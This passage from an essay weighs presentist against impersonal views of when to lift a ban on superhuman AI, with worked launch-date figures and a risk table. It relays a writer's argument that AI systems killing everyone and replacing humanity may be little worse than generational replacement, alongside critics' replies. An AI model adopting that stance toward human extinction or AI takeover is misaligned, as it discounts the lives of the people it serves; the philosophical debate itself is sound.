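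Both can be right, as in their dispute over nuclear waste. But neither point shows whether *K* is closer to 100 years or 10,000, and that difference could shift the launch date in our example by more than a century.

Bostrom said that a preference for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he left for later work. But if satisfying that preference makes living people's lives go better, a presentist can't leave it to a different theory.

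An opponent of pausing AI has argued that the wish is fairly weak. If people cared far more about humanity than about themselves, they would save most of their income for later generations, but most people spend it mainly on themselves and their families. This is weak evidence, because people may reasonably expect their descendants to be richer than they are, and one family's savings can do little to prevent extinction.

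The same writer compares two futures in a thought experiment. In the first, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of humans replaces them. The writer suspects most people would prefer the first, even though humanity dies out in it.

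That seems likely. If people chose the first future and didn't much care about the aliens, their choice would suggest they value humanity's survival at less than about a century of good life plus whatever they would give to avoid the two terrible years. That could be well below the 1,070 years needed to reach the impersonal date in year 0. But people may choose the first future mainly to avoid torture, and their answers might change if the second offered an ordinary life and a peaceful death.

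### Replacement by children and replacement by AI

In a more radical argument, the writer compares extinction with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone now alive will eventually die, their particular values will die with them, and other people with somewhat different values will take over. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, everyone now alive would also be gone and something new would have taken their place. The writer regards both losses as serious, but doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse than replacement by future humans.

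Critics replied that children inherit their parents' genes and much of their culture, so their values are likely to be closer to ours than an AI's. One critic added that we have obligations to the next few generations, as earlier generations had to us. The writer answered that future AI systems won't be arbitrary minds either, because developers will train them on human writing.

For a presentist, a failed launch differs from ordinary replacement in the short run because it kills people decades early. In our example, those alive in year 0 would lose an average of 40 years each. In the long run the two are alike, because a presentist in year 0 has no stake in what happens after year 80. Unless living people have wishes about that period, it makes no difference whether humans, machines or nobody comes next.

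The argument has more effect on the impersonal verdict. So far we have assumed that a failed launch leaves nothing of value. Suppose instead that it leaves an AI civilisation half as good as the future after a successful launch. By our arithmetic, the impersonal threshold doubles to 18%, and the best date moves from year 217 to year 148. If the AI civilisation would be about nine-tenths as good, the best date under the impersonal rule would be year 0, at 80% risk, while presentists would prefer to wait.

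Hardly anyone could justify a figure that high. Nobody knows whether AI systems that had seized power would be conscious, or whether their lives would be good if they were. Even someone who gives AI and human welfare equal weight has a reason to wait while researchers try to find out, since extinction can't be undone. The writer disagrees, arguing that our ignorance gives us no more reason to delay AI than to speed it up, but people who delay can still launch later.

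### A dangerous wait, or a bad future

The gap between the two views narrows quickly as the background risk rises.

| Yearly risk of extinction under the ban | Final presentist date | Impersonal date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Year 42 | Year 437 |
| 0.1% | Year 39 | Year 217 |
| 1% | Year 18 | Year 47 |
| 5% | Year 0 | Year 0 |

The impersonal launch date moves much further than the presentist one because, on the impersonal view, the risk of extinction while waiting is the only reason to hurry. Presentists also have ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry, so a small increase in that risk makes less difference to them. At 5% a year, the risk is high enough that launching immediately is best on both views.

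Gustafsson and Kosonen cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity has a one-in-six chance of dying out in the next 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, which would put the impersonal date at year 164. But Ord attributes much of the danger to AI, and a working ban would remove most of that danger, so the annual risk under a ban could be lower and the impersonal date later.

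The impersonal case for launching also assumes the future would be good. In 2003 Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since people commonly think even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide lives at least as good. Someone less optimistic might expect a successful launch to make life only slightly better, or to bring enormous numbers of miserable lives into existence.

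If the benefits are modest, the total view can support a permanent ban. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without superintelligence. A launch that brought a total of no more than 1,000 years of life per person then alive, including the lives of everyone born later, would never be worth any risk. If people expected the future after a launch to be bad on the whole, the total view would oppose launching even if the launch itself were perfectly safe.

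If the misery fell only on people born later, the ban would be permanent under the impersonal view, but presentists would still recommend a launch once the risk had fallen to their threshold, as long as it would be good for the people alive at the time. In our example, they would recommend it around year 40.
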